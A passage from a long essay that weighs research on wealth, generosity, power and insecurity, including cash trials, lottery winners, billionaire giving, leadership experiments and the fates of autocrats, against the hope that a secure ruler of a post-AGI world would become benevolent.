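However, few of the people in the survey can have gone through anything like a jump to total safety. Kiley and Vaisey showed that adults seldom change in ordinary life, but they could still change a great deal in extraordinary circumstances. The cash trial and the lotteries provide some evidence about this because they changed people's circumstances abruptly. The recipients' broad outlook still mostly stayed the same, except among the British lottery winners, who moved to the right.

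### The distance to a ruler

The sums in these studies were all small by a ruler's standards, and how much that matters depends on how the effect of security changes with wealth. If the effect follows the natural logarithm of wealth, moving from $30,000 to $42,000 a year raises that logarithm by about 0.34. A ruler whose fortune grows from $30 million to $30 trillion sees a rise of about 13.8, which is 41 times as large. An effect too small to notice in the cash trial could therefore be large in the ruler. If the effect stops at some threshold of comfort, the extra trillions would not change the ruler's values.

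The follow-ups were also short compared with the decades or centuries that Herd has in mind. Napier's participants answered within minutes, and OpenResearch's within about three years. Participants in the American trial also knew when the money would stop, and according to its analysis plan, they might have behaved differently with a long-term guarantee. The lottery winners and Cherokee parents had no such end date. The parents' voting did not change, and the American and Swedish winners' views changed little except on their own taxes. The British winners became less egalitarian.

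More time or money would still not give the participants power over anybody. A lottery winner still has to get on with neighbours, obey the law and pay taxes, and becoming calmer or more confident doesn't enable the winner to make other people do things. The winner's relatives can also complain when they get no help, whereas a ruler's subjects might be afraid to.

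## Whether rich people are more generous

People who have been rich for decades are closer to a ruler's position than lottery winners are, and researchers have often compared their behaviour with that of poorer people. These studies compare different people, so they can't show that money made anyone kinder or crueller, but they are a rough test of Herd's hope. If comfort and safety improve most people, those who have had the most of both should be at least a little kinder than everyone else.

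### Small experiments and large surveys

In the early 2010s, most psychologists who studied the subject thought rich people behaved worse than others. In 2012 Paul Piff and colleagues published seven studies in which people of higher social class, which researchers usually measure by income, education and job prestige, behaved less ethically. Higher-class people were more likely to take goods from others and to lie in a negotiation, and more willing to overcharge customers to earn a bonus. In earlier studies by Piff's team, lower-class people gave more to strangers in games and were more willing to help a laboratory partner who arrived late.

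The usual explanation was that people with little money face more threats and have to rely on one another, so they pay closer attention to others and help them more. If that is right, the security that Herd counts on would also remove a reason to notice how other people feel.

Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015) doubted Piff's finding in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior*. Piff's seven studies had between 90 and 274 participants each. Gregory Francis had calculated that even if the effect was real, the chance of all seven studies detecting it was only about 2 percent. Seven studies with a 57 percent chance of success each would give that figure (0.57⁷ ≈ 0.02). Perhaps some failed studies stayed unpublished. The calculation doesn't prove that the effect is false, but it makes the seven successes much weaker evidence than they appear.

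Korndörfer and colleagues then ran eight studies using large representative surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries. Higher-class people were more likely to give to charity, gave a larger percentage of their income, volunteered more and were more helpful in everyday situations. In a game with 1,421 players, they also trusted a stranger more and were more trustworthy. The size of the difference varied, but lower-class people did not score higher for any behaviour, country or measure of class.

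The surveys also help explain a popular belief that the poor give away a larger share of their income. Among American households that gave to charity, those with incomes averaging about $10,500 gave 4.3 percent, while those averaging about $158,000 gave 2.1 percent. But these figures leave out households that gave nothing, which are more common among the poor. If a fifth of the poorer households and four fifths of the richer ones gave, the averages for all households would be 0.9 and 1.7 percent.

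### Letters in the wrong mailbox

Much of the survey evidence relies on what people told interviewers about their own good deeds. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop (2021) instead tested people who did not know they were in an experiment. They put letters meant for someone else into the mailboxes of expensive and cheap homes in a Dutch city and counted how many came back. Finders could see that each envelope held either cash or a payment slip that only the addressee could use.

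The richer households returned substantially more letters. In an earlier version of the work, however, the researchers concluded that rich and poor cared equally about the addressee. They found no difference in preferences after accounting for financial stress and for the greater value of a banknote to someone short of money.

In the inequality *wB* > *c* + *d*, the rich had a lower *c* and about the same *w*. Few experiments separate *c* from *w* so directly, and this one supports Herd's weaker claim, that kindness gets easier, more than his claim that security makes people better. But returning a letter is a minor kindness, and the finders in the expensive homes still had to consider their neighbours and the law.

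### Giving in public and in private

*Social class and prosociality* (2025), by Junhui Wu and colleagues, is the largest review of the dispute and combines 471 studies of more than 2.3 million people in 60 societies. Higher-class people were slightly more prosocial, with a correlation of .065. This means that if we split people in half by class, and separately in half by generosity, about 53 percent of the higher-class people would be in the more generous half, compared with 47 percent of the lower-class people.

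The correlation was .079 for behaviour that took money, time or effort, and only .039 for what people said they intended to do. Stating a kind intention requires none of these, so if the rich cared more, one might expect a clear difference in intentions too. The smaller difference is more consistent with people of all classes wanting to help about equally and the rich being better able to do so.

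The correlation between social class and prosocial behaviour was .065 when other people could see the behaviour, but only .016 in private, or a split of about 51 to 49 between higher and lower classes. In a summary for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (2025), Wu wrote that better-off people were not more prosocial in private, though only a few studies had tested this. Better-off people may care more about the reputation that visible generosity brings.

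If the rich give more mainly because others are watching, that extra generosity should mostly disappear in a ruler nobody can judge. The figures suggest that wealth makes almost no difference to how generous people are in private, so the ruler would be roughly as kind as they would have been without the money.

Privacy is an imperfect stand-in for absolute power, though. Even a donor who gives in private lives among people who can criticise or shun them, while a ruler would be watched by people who could do nothing about what they saw. If rich people give because a good reputation brings them business and allies, a ruler would not need to. If they give because they enjoy admiration, a ruler might go on giving. We cannot tell from the review which motive is at work. The studies of public and private behaviour may also have differed in other ways. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people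 are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, notes that most of the studies came from rich Western societies and that many only measured correlations.

### Means and distance

In *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026) suspected that both sides of the dispute were partly right. Money makes it easier to help, but people who have had to rely on others may respond more strongly when someone in front of them needs help. To test this, they took the 245 studies in Wu's collection that measured actual helping and objective class, and sorted the results by whether helping cost money and whether the helper dealt directly with the recipient. The table shows the average correlation between class and helping.

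| | Direct contact | No direct contact |
|---|---|---|
| Helping cost money | .02 | .12 |
| Helping cost no money | .02 | .08 |

Richer people helped more at a distance, especially when helping took money. Face to face, they helped hardly more than anyone else. This does not match Piff's finding that richer people help less, though Stark and colleagues think that result could reappear in an experiment where helping required no sacrifice.

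They also looked for the reasons in a survey that followed 8,525 Germans. Better-off people were more satisfied with their income, and people who were more satisfied gave a larger share of it to charity. Better-off people also felt less dependent on things outside their control, as measured by a single question about whether their life was in their own hands. People who felt less dependent spent less time caring for others, but the effect of class through this feeling was tiny. One unit on the class scale, a little more than a standard deviation, reduced caring by about eleven seconds per working day.

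A post-scarcity ruler would have unlimited means and would usually help at a distance, which is where rich people look most generous compared with poor people. But the correlation of .12 is probably due in large part to poor people being unable to afford donations, so it is weak evidence of how much the rich care. Direct contact with people in need also seems to be what moves those who have little to give, and a ruler served by machines would rarely have it.

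### Millionaires and future lawyers

The higher-class people in these studies were mostly comfortable rather than rich. Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy (2015) studied people with at least €1 million in the bank. Each could divide €100 with a low-income stranger, and on average they gave away about 70 percent, far more than ordinary participants usually give in such games. They gave less when the stranger could reject the offer and leave both of them with nothing. This is encouraging for Herd, because the millionaires were more generous to someone who had no power over them.

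However, the sums were trivial for them. Someone who gives €70 to a poor stranger because the stranger needs it more could give away thousands for the same reason, but the participants presumably kept most of their money. They gave when someone presented them with a needy person and asked them to decide, and a ruler could arrange never to be asked.

Raymond Fisman and colleagues (2015) tested students at Yale Law School, many of whom would go on to powerful jobs. The students divided money with an anonymous person, and the cost of giving changed from round to round. Compared with a broad sample of Americans, they kept more for themselves, and they cared more about increasing the total and less about equal shares. People with these preferences give generously when each dollar they give up brings the other person several, and give little when giving is expensive. Abundance would make this kind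 of selfishness less harmful, since a ruler could give a lot while giving up almost nothing.

Rich people are less generous in their politics than in games. Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright (2013) interviewed 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area. Only 17 percent thought the government should redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52 percent of the general public. The wealthy respondents would have paid those taxes themselves, which may explain much of the gap, as it may for lottery winners. The sample was small because very rich people are hard to recruit.

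### What billionaires give away

Billionaires are the closest thing to people without material wants. According to ThinkAdvisor's *11 Most Generous Billionaires* (2023), *Forbes* estimated that the 400 richest Americans had given more than $250 billion to charity over their lives, less than 6 percent of their combined wealth. The share was 4.6 percent in the 2025 list, down from 5 percent the year before, according to a *Forbes* article republished by Graphic Online.

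These percentages may sound higher than what ordinary people give because they compare a lifetime of gifts with a fortune at one moment. *Forbes* divides each person's lifetime gifts by their current wealth plus those gifts, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Forbes’ Adjusted Rankings Reveal Swelling Fortunes, Meager Rates of Giving*. A household that earns $158,000 a year and gives 2.1 percent of it for thirty years will have given about $100,000. If it ends up with $1 million, it scores 9 percent, twice the figure for the 400 richest Americans.

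Giving also already costs the very rich little. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026), in *Gilded Giving 2026*, a report from a think tank that campaigns against inequality, estimate that taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of every dollar an ultra-wealthy American donates. The donor may then be only 27 cents poorer, and would probably never have spent that money anyway. If low cost were enough to make people generous, billionaires should give away much more than they do.

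Rich people also differ greatly in how much they give. MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder, gave $7 billion in 2025, about a third of the money given in very large gifts in the United States, as Lake (2026) reports in *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts*. Elon Musk had given 0.06 percent of his fortune, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*, and among the twelve richest Americans only Warren Buffett had given more than 10 percent.

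This spread matters more than the average when the question is about one ruler, because other people's large donations can't make up for a ruler who gives nothing. Of the 400 people on the 2025 *Forbes* list, 40 percent had given less than 1 percent of their wealth and three quarters had given less than 5 percent. A ruler drawn at random from that list would most likely have given very little so far.

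The list may make the rich look less generous than they are. People who give away most of their money early drop off it, and AM 590 The Answer, an American radio station, notes that only 19 of the 50 biggest donors of 2025 were among the 400 richest. Many billionaires also wait until they die to give. According to *The Myth of the Generous Billionaire* (Fowler, 2026), Buffett died in December 2026 with more than $150 billion, 99 percent of it destined for charity. He had once told a reporter that he had "never given up a meal, a movie, a vacation trip" to give.

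By his own account, then, Buffett's kindness meant giving up nothing he would have enjoyed, much as Herd expects of a ruler. But gifts at death are weak evidence about a ruler who might live for centuries, because a dying billionaire has no further use for the money, while a ruler who never expects to die might always have a use for it.

### Three ways to value a gift

Herd writes that "absolute power makes generosity very cheap", and asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone. Simple arithmetic shows when this argument holds. Let *W* be the ruler's wealth, *g* what they give away and *a* the weight they put on giving. In this part, *c* is what they spend on themselves, so *c* + *g* = *W*.

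Suppose first that the ruler's satisfaction is ln *c* + *a* ln *g*, as in the earlier example of a gift to one stranger. The ruler will give until the last dollar is worth the same whether the ruler spends it or gives it away, which happens when 1/*c* = *a*/*g*. The share given away is

*g*/*W* = *a*/(1 + *a*),

or about 1 percent if *a* = 0.01. The ruler gives the same share at any level of wealth, so the gifts grow as fast as the fortune.

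If satisfaction is *c* + *a* ln *g*, each extra dollar the ruler spends on themselves (*c*) always adds 1 to satisfaction, while each extra dollar they give away (*g*) adds about *a*/*g*. They therefore stop giving when *a*/*g* = 1, or *g* = *a*. As the ruler gets richer beyond that point, the gift stays fixed at *a* and its share of the fortune shrinks towards zero.

If a ruler's satisfaction is ln *c* + *a g*, where *c* is what they spend on themselves and *g* is what they give, each extra unit of spending adds less satisfaction, but the value of giving doesn't fall. This could be true of someone with billions of poor people to help. The ruler spends on themselves until *c* = 1/*a*, where another unit of either adds the same satisfaction, and gives away everything above that.

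The next table chooses *a* separately for each formula so that a person with $1 billion gives away 1 percent.

| Satisfaction | Gift out of $1 billion | Gift out of $1 trillion | Gift out of $1 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln *c* + *a* ln *g* | $10 million | $10 billion | $10 trillion |
| *c* + *a* ln *g* | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| ln *c* + *a g* | $10 million | $999 billion | All but $1 billion |

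Everyone in this table keeps the same values throughout. Three billionaires who behave identically today could give away a millionth of a percent, 1 percent or practically all of a much larger fortune. The most generous differs from the stingiest in having selfish wants that can be fully satisfied.

The evidence is mixed. Korndörfer and colleagues found that people of higher class give a larger share of their income, which suggests that wants can be at least partly satisfied. Among the 400 richest Americans, lifetime gifts fell from just under 6 percent of wealth to 4.6 percent in two years as their fortunes grew, which is what we would expect if wants were never satisfied. But this percentage also falls when share prices rise, even if nobody has become less generous. ThinkAdvisor's *10 Most Generous American Billionaires* (2024) reports that the 400 gained nearly $1 trillion in a single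 year, and giving away that much takes time.

Few billionaires behave as ln *c* + *a g* predicts, spending up to a limit and giving away the rest. Buffett ate $2.95 breakfasts and still kept most of his fortune until he died. Such people can't be keeping their money mainly to buy goods and services. They may want control of a company, something to leave their children, or high standing among other rich people, which abundance can't give to everyone.

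Many people give nothing at all, though Herd thinks that people who give exactly zero to strangers are rare. Another LessWrong writer pointed out that the median American gives zero to fight global poverty. A small change to the arithmetic shows why someone who gives nothing might still care about the recipient. Suppose the recipient already has an amount *y*, so the giver's satisfaction is ln *c* + *a* ln(*y* + *g*). The best gift is then zero until *W* exceeds *y*/*a*. If *y* is $1,000 and *a* is 0.001, a person gives nothing until they have $1 million.

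This supports Herd's argument, because somebody who gives nothing today might still give a great deal as a ruler. The same excuse is weaker for a billionaire. Several of the 400 admit they have given nothing, and under this formula someone with $1 billion who gives nothing to a person with $1,000 must have an *a* of one millionth or less. An *a* that small would still lead to large gifts from a big enough fortune, but it is hard to distinguish from not caring at all.

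### Whether 1 percent would be enough

If a ruler's fortune were large enough, giving away even a grudging 1 percent would make everyone else rich. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay about wealth after the arrival of human-level AI, estimates that if American billionaires spent 1 percent of their wealth on foreigners, their wealth would have to double 16 times for that share to provide $500,000 to every person on Earth.

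The 400 richest Americans had $5.4 trillion in 2024. One percent of that is $54 billion, or less than $7 for each of about 8 billion people. If their wealth doubled sixteen times, growing 65,536-fold, the same one percent share would be roughly $440,000 per person. At historical rates that growth would take centuries, but if AI made the economy double every three months, it would take four years.

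Sixty percent of the 400 richest Americans in 2025 had already given away at least 1 percent of their wealth. But they gave to causes they liked, including museums and universities as well as the poor. The argument works only if the ruler spends the 1 percent on existing people, and cousin_it worried that the ruler might prefer new creatures or a chosen few. Money would also do little for subjects whom the ruler enjoyed dominating, since they could be rich by present standards and still have no say in how they lived.

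Critics on LessWrong also doubt that selfish wants have any limit. One compared the hope for universal plenty to that of a peasant in 1023 who expected the French to be so rich by 2023 that no foreigner would die of a preventable disease. Another commenter, replying to similar pessimism, had asked what a Californian would do with tens of thousands of stars instead of two or three. The critic answered that more stars mean more energy, and more energy means a longer life before the universe runs down. Someone who valued every additional year equally would fit the formula *c* + *a* ln *g*, and would always rather keep the next star than give it away.

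If that is right, today's billionaires may be more generous than an immortal ruler would be, since they can't buy many extra years and will have to leave their money to somebody. But few people plan like this. Another commenter observed that most people don't donate to life-extension research, though it could benefit them. A ruler with ordinary human impatience might well feel, after acquiring a thousand stars, that there was enough to share. The critics' comparison with France also involves much less growth in wealth than a ruler would see, so a fixed share would have bought far less in France.

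### Competition for the surplus

cousin_it has a more basic objection, which is that there may never be a surplus. In his view "competition prevents post-scarcity", because rivals can burn any amount of resources in fighting each other, and anyone who refuses to join in gets taken over. Helping ordinary people makes an AI's owner a weaker competitor, so he expects the owners who care least about people to win.

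Herd replied that a period of intense competition would probably be short, since nobody can spend everything on weapons forever without using them. He thought that even if it lasted, 1 percent of an exponentially growing economy would give people more than they have ever had.

The length of the rivalry makes a large difference. Suppose two rivals grow at the same rate, except that one gives away 1 percent of its resources every year. After five years the generous one is still 95 percent as large as the other (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95), but after a century it is only 37 percent as large. Generosity would therefore do little harm in a short contest but could ruin anyone who kept it up through a long one, unless defence were so much easier than attack that the smaller side could hold out.

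The objection doesn't apply directly to a post-scarcity ruler, who by definition has no rivals. cousin_it accepts that plenty might be possible if a single benevolent power handed it out, but he doubts that the power would be benevolent. He argues that if people were good enough by nature, rich countries would not have so much easily preventable homelessness. Homelessness is an imperfect test of goodwill, because ending it takes agreement among voters, landlords and several levels of government, which a ruler wouldn't need. But most billionaires could pay to house a great many people without anyone's permission, and few have done so on that scale.

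## Experiments on power and on power under threat

Rulers can decide what happens to other people, a kind of control that wealth gives only to a limited degree. Psychologists have studied this control by putting participants in charge of a small group for a short time. They usually pick the leaders at random, because people who seek power in ordinary life may already be more ruthless than others. In some experiments, they also told leaders either that their position was safe or that they could lose it. These experiments are the closest laboratory tests of Herd's claim that rulers behave badly because they are insecure.

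### Two accounts of what power does

In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed that power leads people to pursue what they want with less restraint, because they depend less on others. People without power have to watch for threats and consider how others will react. *Leadership and the Psychology of Power*, a book chapter on the same theme, adds that leaders tend to see other people in terms of their own goals and to pay less attention to social norms. They also become less self-conscious, because other people's opinions of them have fewer consequences.

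If this is right, a post-scarcity ruler should be extremely inconsiderate, because they would depend on nobody. In the inequality *wB* > *c* + *d*, power lowers *w*, the weight the ruler gives to other people's welfare. Making the ruler safer would not help, and might make things worse by removing their last reason to care what others think.

Other psychologists think power mostly lets people act on the traits they already have. In 2012 Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported that power made people more selfish if being moral was not an important part of how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it was. An article in Nautilus, a science magazine, says a decent person who suddenly becomes president will get nicer. On this account *w* stays roughly the same, and the outcome depends on who takes power. This fits Herd's expectation that well-meaning people will behave better once they are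 safe, but not his claim that their character will improve.

Many of the experiments behind both accounts only asked people to remember or imagine having power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, objected that imagining power may differ from having it, and that participants may guess what the researchers hope to see. Experiments that give people real control over someone else's work or money are more convincing.

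### Leaders who could lose their position

*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments on when leaders put their own power ahead of their group. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes these experiments and several follow-ups. The researchers told some participants that they would lead a group and that nobody's role could change, and told other leaders that roles might change depending on how everyone performed. In a third condition, all participants had equal authority. Leaders could make decisions for the group, evaluate its members and give or withhold rewards.

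A questionnaire measured how much each participant wanted to dominate others, using statements such as "I like to give orders and get things going". The researchers then mentioned that one group member was especially good at the task. A leader who cared about the group's success would give this person an important role, but a leader who might be replaced had a reason not to.

Most leaders acted in the group's interest, except those who both wanted to dominate and could lose their position. In one experiment, these leaders made the skilled member hold the stopwatch while less able people built a puzzle. In another, they sent the skilled member away and kept someone inept. They also held back most of the best clues to a problem their group was trying to solve.

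In the follow-ups, insecure leaders of this type kept talented subordinates from talking to the rest of the group and paired them with people unlikely to get on with them. They also gave an analytically gifted person a creative task, although the researchers had told them that people do best in roles that match their skills. *On keeping your enemies close* (Mead and Maner, 2012) reports three experiments in which such leaders stayed physically close to a talented subordinate, apparently to watch them.

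Leaders who knew that their position was safe did none of this, even if they scored high on wanting to dominate. Maner and Case concluded that unstable power may corrupt people more than absolute power does, which is almost exactly Herd's view. The effect of safety on dominant people is especially encouraging because they are the ones most likely to reach the top.

Other researchers have found similar effects of insecurity. Rice Business, a magazine from Rice University's business school, describes a set of studies in which people who imagined being a vice-president with an unstable job trusted their co-workers less. Real managers who thought their jobs were unstable also expressed more distrust of subordinates. The University of Groningen's *The fear of losing power deters leaders from delegating* reports that leaders who feared for their position gave senior employees less say in important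 decisions.

### What safety changed in these leaders

Maner and Mead's results could arise without any change in how much leaders cared about their groups. Suppose that promoting the skilled member brings the group a benefit of 4, and that every leader weights this benefit at 0.3, so *wB* is 1.2. One leader values their position at 10. If promoting the skilled member creates a 20 percent chance of losing it, the expected loss is 2, and the leader sidelines the skilled member. If the position is safe, the expected loss is zero, and the leader promotes them. Another leader, who values the position at only 3, has an expected loss of 0.6 under the same threat, and so promotes the skilled member whether or not the position is safe.

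This matches what happened in the experiments, even though *w* stays at 0.3 for everybody. The experiments therefore support Herd's weaker claim, that safety makes kindness less of a sacrifice, but give little evidence that it makes people kinder.

The safe leaders also had almost nothing to gain by harming their group. The researchers had told them their job was to help it perform well, and leaders who liked being in charge stayed in charge while helping. A ruler who enjoys control would face a harder choice, because being kind to people often means letting them live as they like. In the inequality, the experiments reduced *c* while keeping *d* close to zero.

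When their group was competing against another, dominant leaders also stopped undermining talented subordinates and began to see them as allies, even if the leaders' own position was insecure. This suggests that leaders treat people better when they need them. A post-scarcity ruler would have no rival group to defeat and no need for talented subordinates.

In a 2007 experiment by Maner and other colleagues, participants pumped up a simulated balloon, earning more with each pump but losing the money if it burst. Leaders who could lose their position became cautious if they cared strongly about rank. Leaders whose position was safe took relatively large risks whatever their motives. A secure ruler might likewise be more willing to gamble, and other people could bear the losses.

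Georgesen and Harris (2006), in *Holding onto power*, tested whether a boss's opinion of a subordinate also matters. They randomly assigned 242 participants to be bosses or employees, told some bosses that their role was secure and others that it was not, and led the bosses to expect their employee to be either good or bad at solving problems. Bosses who expected a poor performance offered less prize money. The results were worst when these bosses had also been told their role was insecure.

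If the participants worked in pairs, there were about 30 bosses in each of the four conditions. By the formula used earlier for the superhero experiments, comparing two groups of this size gives a margin of error of about half a standard deviation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result fits Maner and Mead's and came from a different research team. It also suggests that people who work with a superintelligence every day may come to think very little of what ordinary people can do, even if they feel safe.

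### Bosses who feel inadequate

A leader whose job is safe can still feel incompetent. In *When the Boss Feels Inadequate*, Fast and Chen (2009) ran four studies of whether feeling incompetent makes powerful people aggressive. They measured participants' power at work in two studies, asked participants to recall having power in another, and gave them a powerful role in the laboratory in the fourth.

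Powerful people who felt incompetent were more aggressive in all four studies. In one laboratory test, they sabotaged a partner's chance of winning money by choosing harder tasks. In another test, they chose a loud horn over a quiet sound or silence to tell a subordinate that an answer was wrong, according to Management-Issues' *Feelings of inadequacy fuel bullying*. People who felt incompetent but had no power did not react this way.

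The aggression disappeared when the researchers made these people feel better about themselves. In one study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *What To Do When the Boss is a Bully?*, they did this by telling participants they had an aptitude for leadership. In another, people with power in real life wrote about a value important to them and afterwards no longer described themselves as highly aggressive, the British Psychological Society reports.

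This is good evidence for a broad version of Herd's view. Power was harmless in these studies when people felt secure about themselves, and a few minutes of reassurance was enough to make them feel that way. But the threat in these studies was to people's pride, and a superintelligence that protected a ruler from every rival would not necessarily protect the ruler's pride. It might even hurt the ruler's pride, because it would be better than the ruler at almost everything, including governing.

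Fast and Chen noted that their results help explain why subordinates flatter their bosses. This is a problem for Herd, who expects that hearing honest criticism while safe will help a ruler grow. Fast and Chen's participants were in no physical danger, yet feeling incompetent made the powerful ones more aggressive. An AI that flattered the ruler might prevent some cruelty, but it would also mislead the ruler about how people were doing.

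Writing about an important value also calmed people, without anyone having to lie to them, so flattery may not be the only remedy. An AI could perhaps learn to reassure a ruler this way before delivering bad news, but nobody knows whether the reassurance would still work after many repetitions.

### Leaders who were safe and still took the money

Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders power that nobody could take away. In their first experiment, they randomly chose 162 of 478 Swiss business students as leaders and let each leader decide how much to pay themselves and their followers. The decisions were anonymous, the followers had no say, and everyone received real money.

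Each leader could keep a default split, share more equally or take extra. Taking extra gave the leader 50 points but reduced the followers' total by 60, so the group ended up with fewer points. To vary power, the researchers gave some leaders three followers instead of one, and gave some a fourth option, which added 150 points for the leader and took 180 from the followers. The table shows the estimated share of leaders who took extra.

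| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

No leader had anything to fear. If insecurity were the main reason powerful people behave badly, most of these leaders should have left the money alone, and giving them more power should have made little difference.

The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had accepted. Before choosing 168 leaders, the researchers asked participants what a responsible leader would do. Only about 3 percent said a responsible leader would take extra, and the researchers told everyone the result. The leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages. Some had one follower and three options throughout, while 72 received two more followers in the second stage and the fourth option in the third.

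Among leaders who had not endorsed taking extra, 47 percent of those with little power never took extra in the last two stages, compared with only 19 percent of those who gained power. People who scored as honest on a personality test took less at first, but gaining power affected them about as much as it affected others. This counts against the idea that power only reveals character, because if it did, their honesty should have protected them.

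Other results fit that idea better. Power increased selfishness more than twice as much in people with high testosterone as in those with low. Mead and colleagues (2018) suggested that power feeds narcissism in such people, making them feel entitled to special treatment. If so, power does change people, but some much more than others.

Bendahan and colleagues explain their results with a formula for a leader's satisfaction,

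*U* = *L* + *lx* − *k*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0).

Here *L* is what the leader starts with, *x* is how much they take, *l* is the gain from each unit, and *n* is the most that other people consider acceptable. *k*(*p*) is the discomfort of going one unit beyond that limit, and the leader exceeds it if *l* is larger than *k*(*p*). The researchers assume that *k* falls as power *p* rises, meaning that people with more power feel less bad about taking too much.

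But leaders might have taken more even if their feelings had not changed. In the second experiment, a leader with one follower could raise their own pay from 100 to 150 points by cutting the follower's from 70 to 10. With three followers, the same gain left each of them with 50, so taking extra did much less harm to any one person.

If satisfaction depends on the logarithm of pay, the leader gains ln(150/100), or about 0.41. A single follower loses ln(70/10), or about 1.95, while three followers together lose 3 × ln(70/50), or about 1.01. A leader will take the money if *w* is below 0.21 in the first case and below 0.40 in the second. A leader with a *w* of 0.3 would therefore take the money from three followers but not from one, despite caring equally about followers in both cases.

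The fourth option also made selfishness much more profitable. Leaders who gained power had an estimated 20 percent chance of taking extra in all five rounds of the first stage. This rose to 25 percent when they got more followers, an increase that could have been random, and to 39 percent when they could take 150 points. For the other leaders it stayed between 13 and 15 percent. Much of the effect may therefore have come from the temptation of a larger payoff.

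The experiment suggests that feeling safe is not enough to stop people from taking something they want. Herd could fairly reply that a post-scarcity ruler would have no reason to take anyone's money. But such a ruler may still want things that a superintelligence can't manufacture, such as sincere loyalty or the company of a particular person.

### Deserved power and felt responsibility

The leaders who broke their own rule resemble the powerful participants in research by Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky (2010; abstract in *Notes on the Psychology of Power*). They condemned other people's cheating more than powerless participants did, but cheated more themselves. People who thought their power was illegitimate judged themselves more strictly than they judged others. Stapel later admitted to fabricating data in other research. Lammers says that an investigating committee cleared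 this paper, but it still deserves less weight than the experiments by Bendahan's team.

If the result is real, a ruler who felt undeserving might be more careful. That feeling is probably uncommon among people who have fought for power, since even some recipients in the American cash trial credited their own work ethic.

Power can also make people feel responsible for others. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, distinguished controlling what happens to people from merely feeling powerful. Many experiments produce only the feeling. Tost and Hana Johnson later found that actual control over subordinates can increase a leader's sense of responsibility for them. Parents, doctors and ship's captains, for example, often take their duties more seriously because others depend on them.

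This is one of the few findings that suggest power could raise *w*, and it applies to a ruler everybody depends on. However, the leaders in Bendahan's experiment also had actual control, and most of those with the greatest power took money from their followers, so control alone evidently doesn't produce enough responsibility. It may matter whether leaders know the people they control, and a ruler could know only a tiny fraction of their subjects. Someone who feels responsible may also decide that they know best and force a creed on people, as cousin_it feared.

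Time in power could weaken any such feeling. In an interview with Rice Business, a researcher on leadership said that people become more cynical about trust the longer they hold power. They rely more on force, so they never find out whether others would have followed them willingly. This conflicts with Herd's expectation that time improves a ruler, but he could reply that these leaders still had to fight to keep their jobs.

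### Whether a safe ruler would try to earn admiration

Herd conceded to a reader that a physically safe ruler would still care what others thought. He thinks this worry is much less stressful than the fear that rebels would torture the ruler's family, and he expects the ruler to win admiration by giving people what they want.

Maner and Case's work partly supports him. They distinguish dominance, getting one's way through fear or force, from prestige, the respect others freely give to someone with useful skills or knowledge. In their experiments, people who mainly wanted prestige were good leaders. They gave talented subordinates important roles and shared information, even when they risked losing their position by doing so.

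*To lead or to be liked* (Case, Bae and Maner, 2018) examined a drawback of wanting admiration. In five experiments with 1,110 participants, leaders had to choose between what their group preferred and what would help it perform best. Leaders who wanted prestige chose what they thought was best when the choice was private, but chose whatever was popular when it was public. The same pattern appeared when the researchers prompted people to think about prestige, so the desire for admiration probably caused it.

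By Herd's standard this is a mild fault, since he wants a ruler who gives people what they want. It might even stop a ruler from imposing an unpopular ideology. But the result depends on whose admiration the ruler wants. A ruler who wanted only the admiration of a few friends, or of the majority in a divided country, could win it by mistreating everybody else. Herd concedes that being horrible can win status with some crowds.

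People who want admiration also tend to want control. In Maner's studies, the two motives correlated at about .30 to .65. Cheng and colleagues (2013) watched groups of strangers work on a task together and found that people gained influence through either dominance or prestige. The dominant people had influence even though they were not well liked.

According to Maner and Case, dominance is kept in check partly by other people's ability to resist it. Small hunter-gatherer bands used to humiliate or expel anyone who became too domineering, so the main way to gain rank was to be useful. Maner and Case expect people to turn to dominance where groups lack such defences. The subjects of a post-scarcity ruler would have none, so the ruler would no longer have to earn respect, but could still choose to.

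Herd's reply also holds only if the ruler keeps caring what other people think. If power makes people less self-conscious, as Keltner and others argue, a ruler may gradually stop caring, and admiration will no longer give them a reason to be kind. A ruler who keeps caring can still be hurt by criticism, and the bosses Fast and Chen studied were most aggressive when their pride was hurt.

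## Whether autocrats behave better when their hold is secure

Autocrats have held far more power than participants in laboratory studies, over far more people and for years at a time. Herd gives little weight to how they used it because he thinks none of them was ever safe. The evidence on how autocrats lost power mostly supports his view that they were not safe.

### How autocrats fall

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) examined 303 dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional process. Insiders, meaning members of the dictator's own circle, government or security forces, removed 205 of them, while popular uprisings removed only 32.

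Losing power was also dangerous. Goemans (2008) found in *Which Way Out?* that about 8 percent of leaders who left office in a regular way suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80 percent of those who fell to coups or other irregular means.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), compared different kinds of dictatorship. In personalist ones, where one man controls policy and appointments, 69 percent of leaders were exiled, imprisoned or killed after they fell. In dictatorships run by a ruling party that could sometimes restrain the leader, 37 percent were. Leaders' fates also depended on what followed their rule. The table shows the share of fallen leaders who escaped exile, prison and death when the whole regime collapsed.

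| Kind of dictatorship | A new dictatorship followed | Democracy followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling party | 36% | 80% |
| Military | 37% | 63% |
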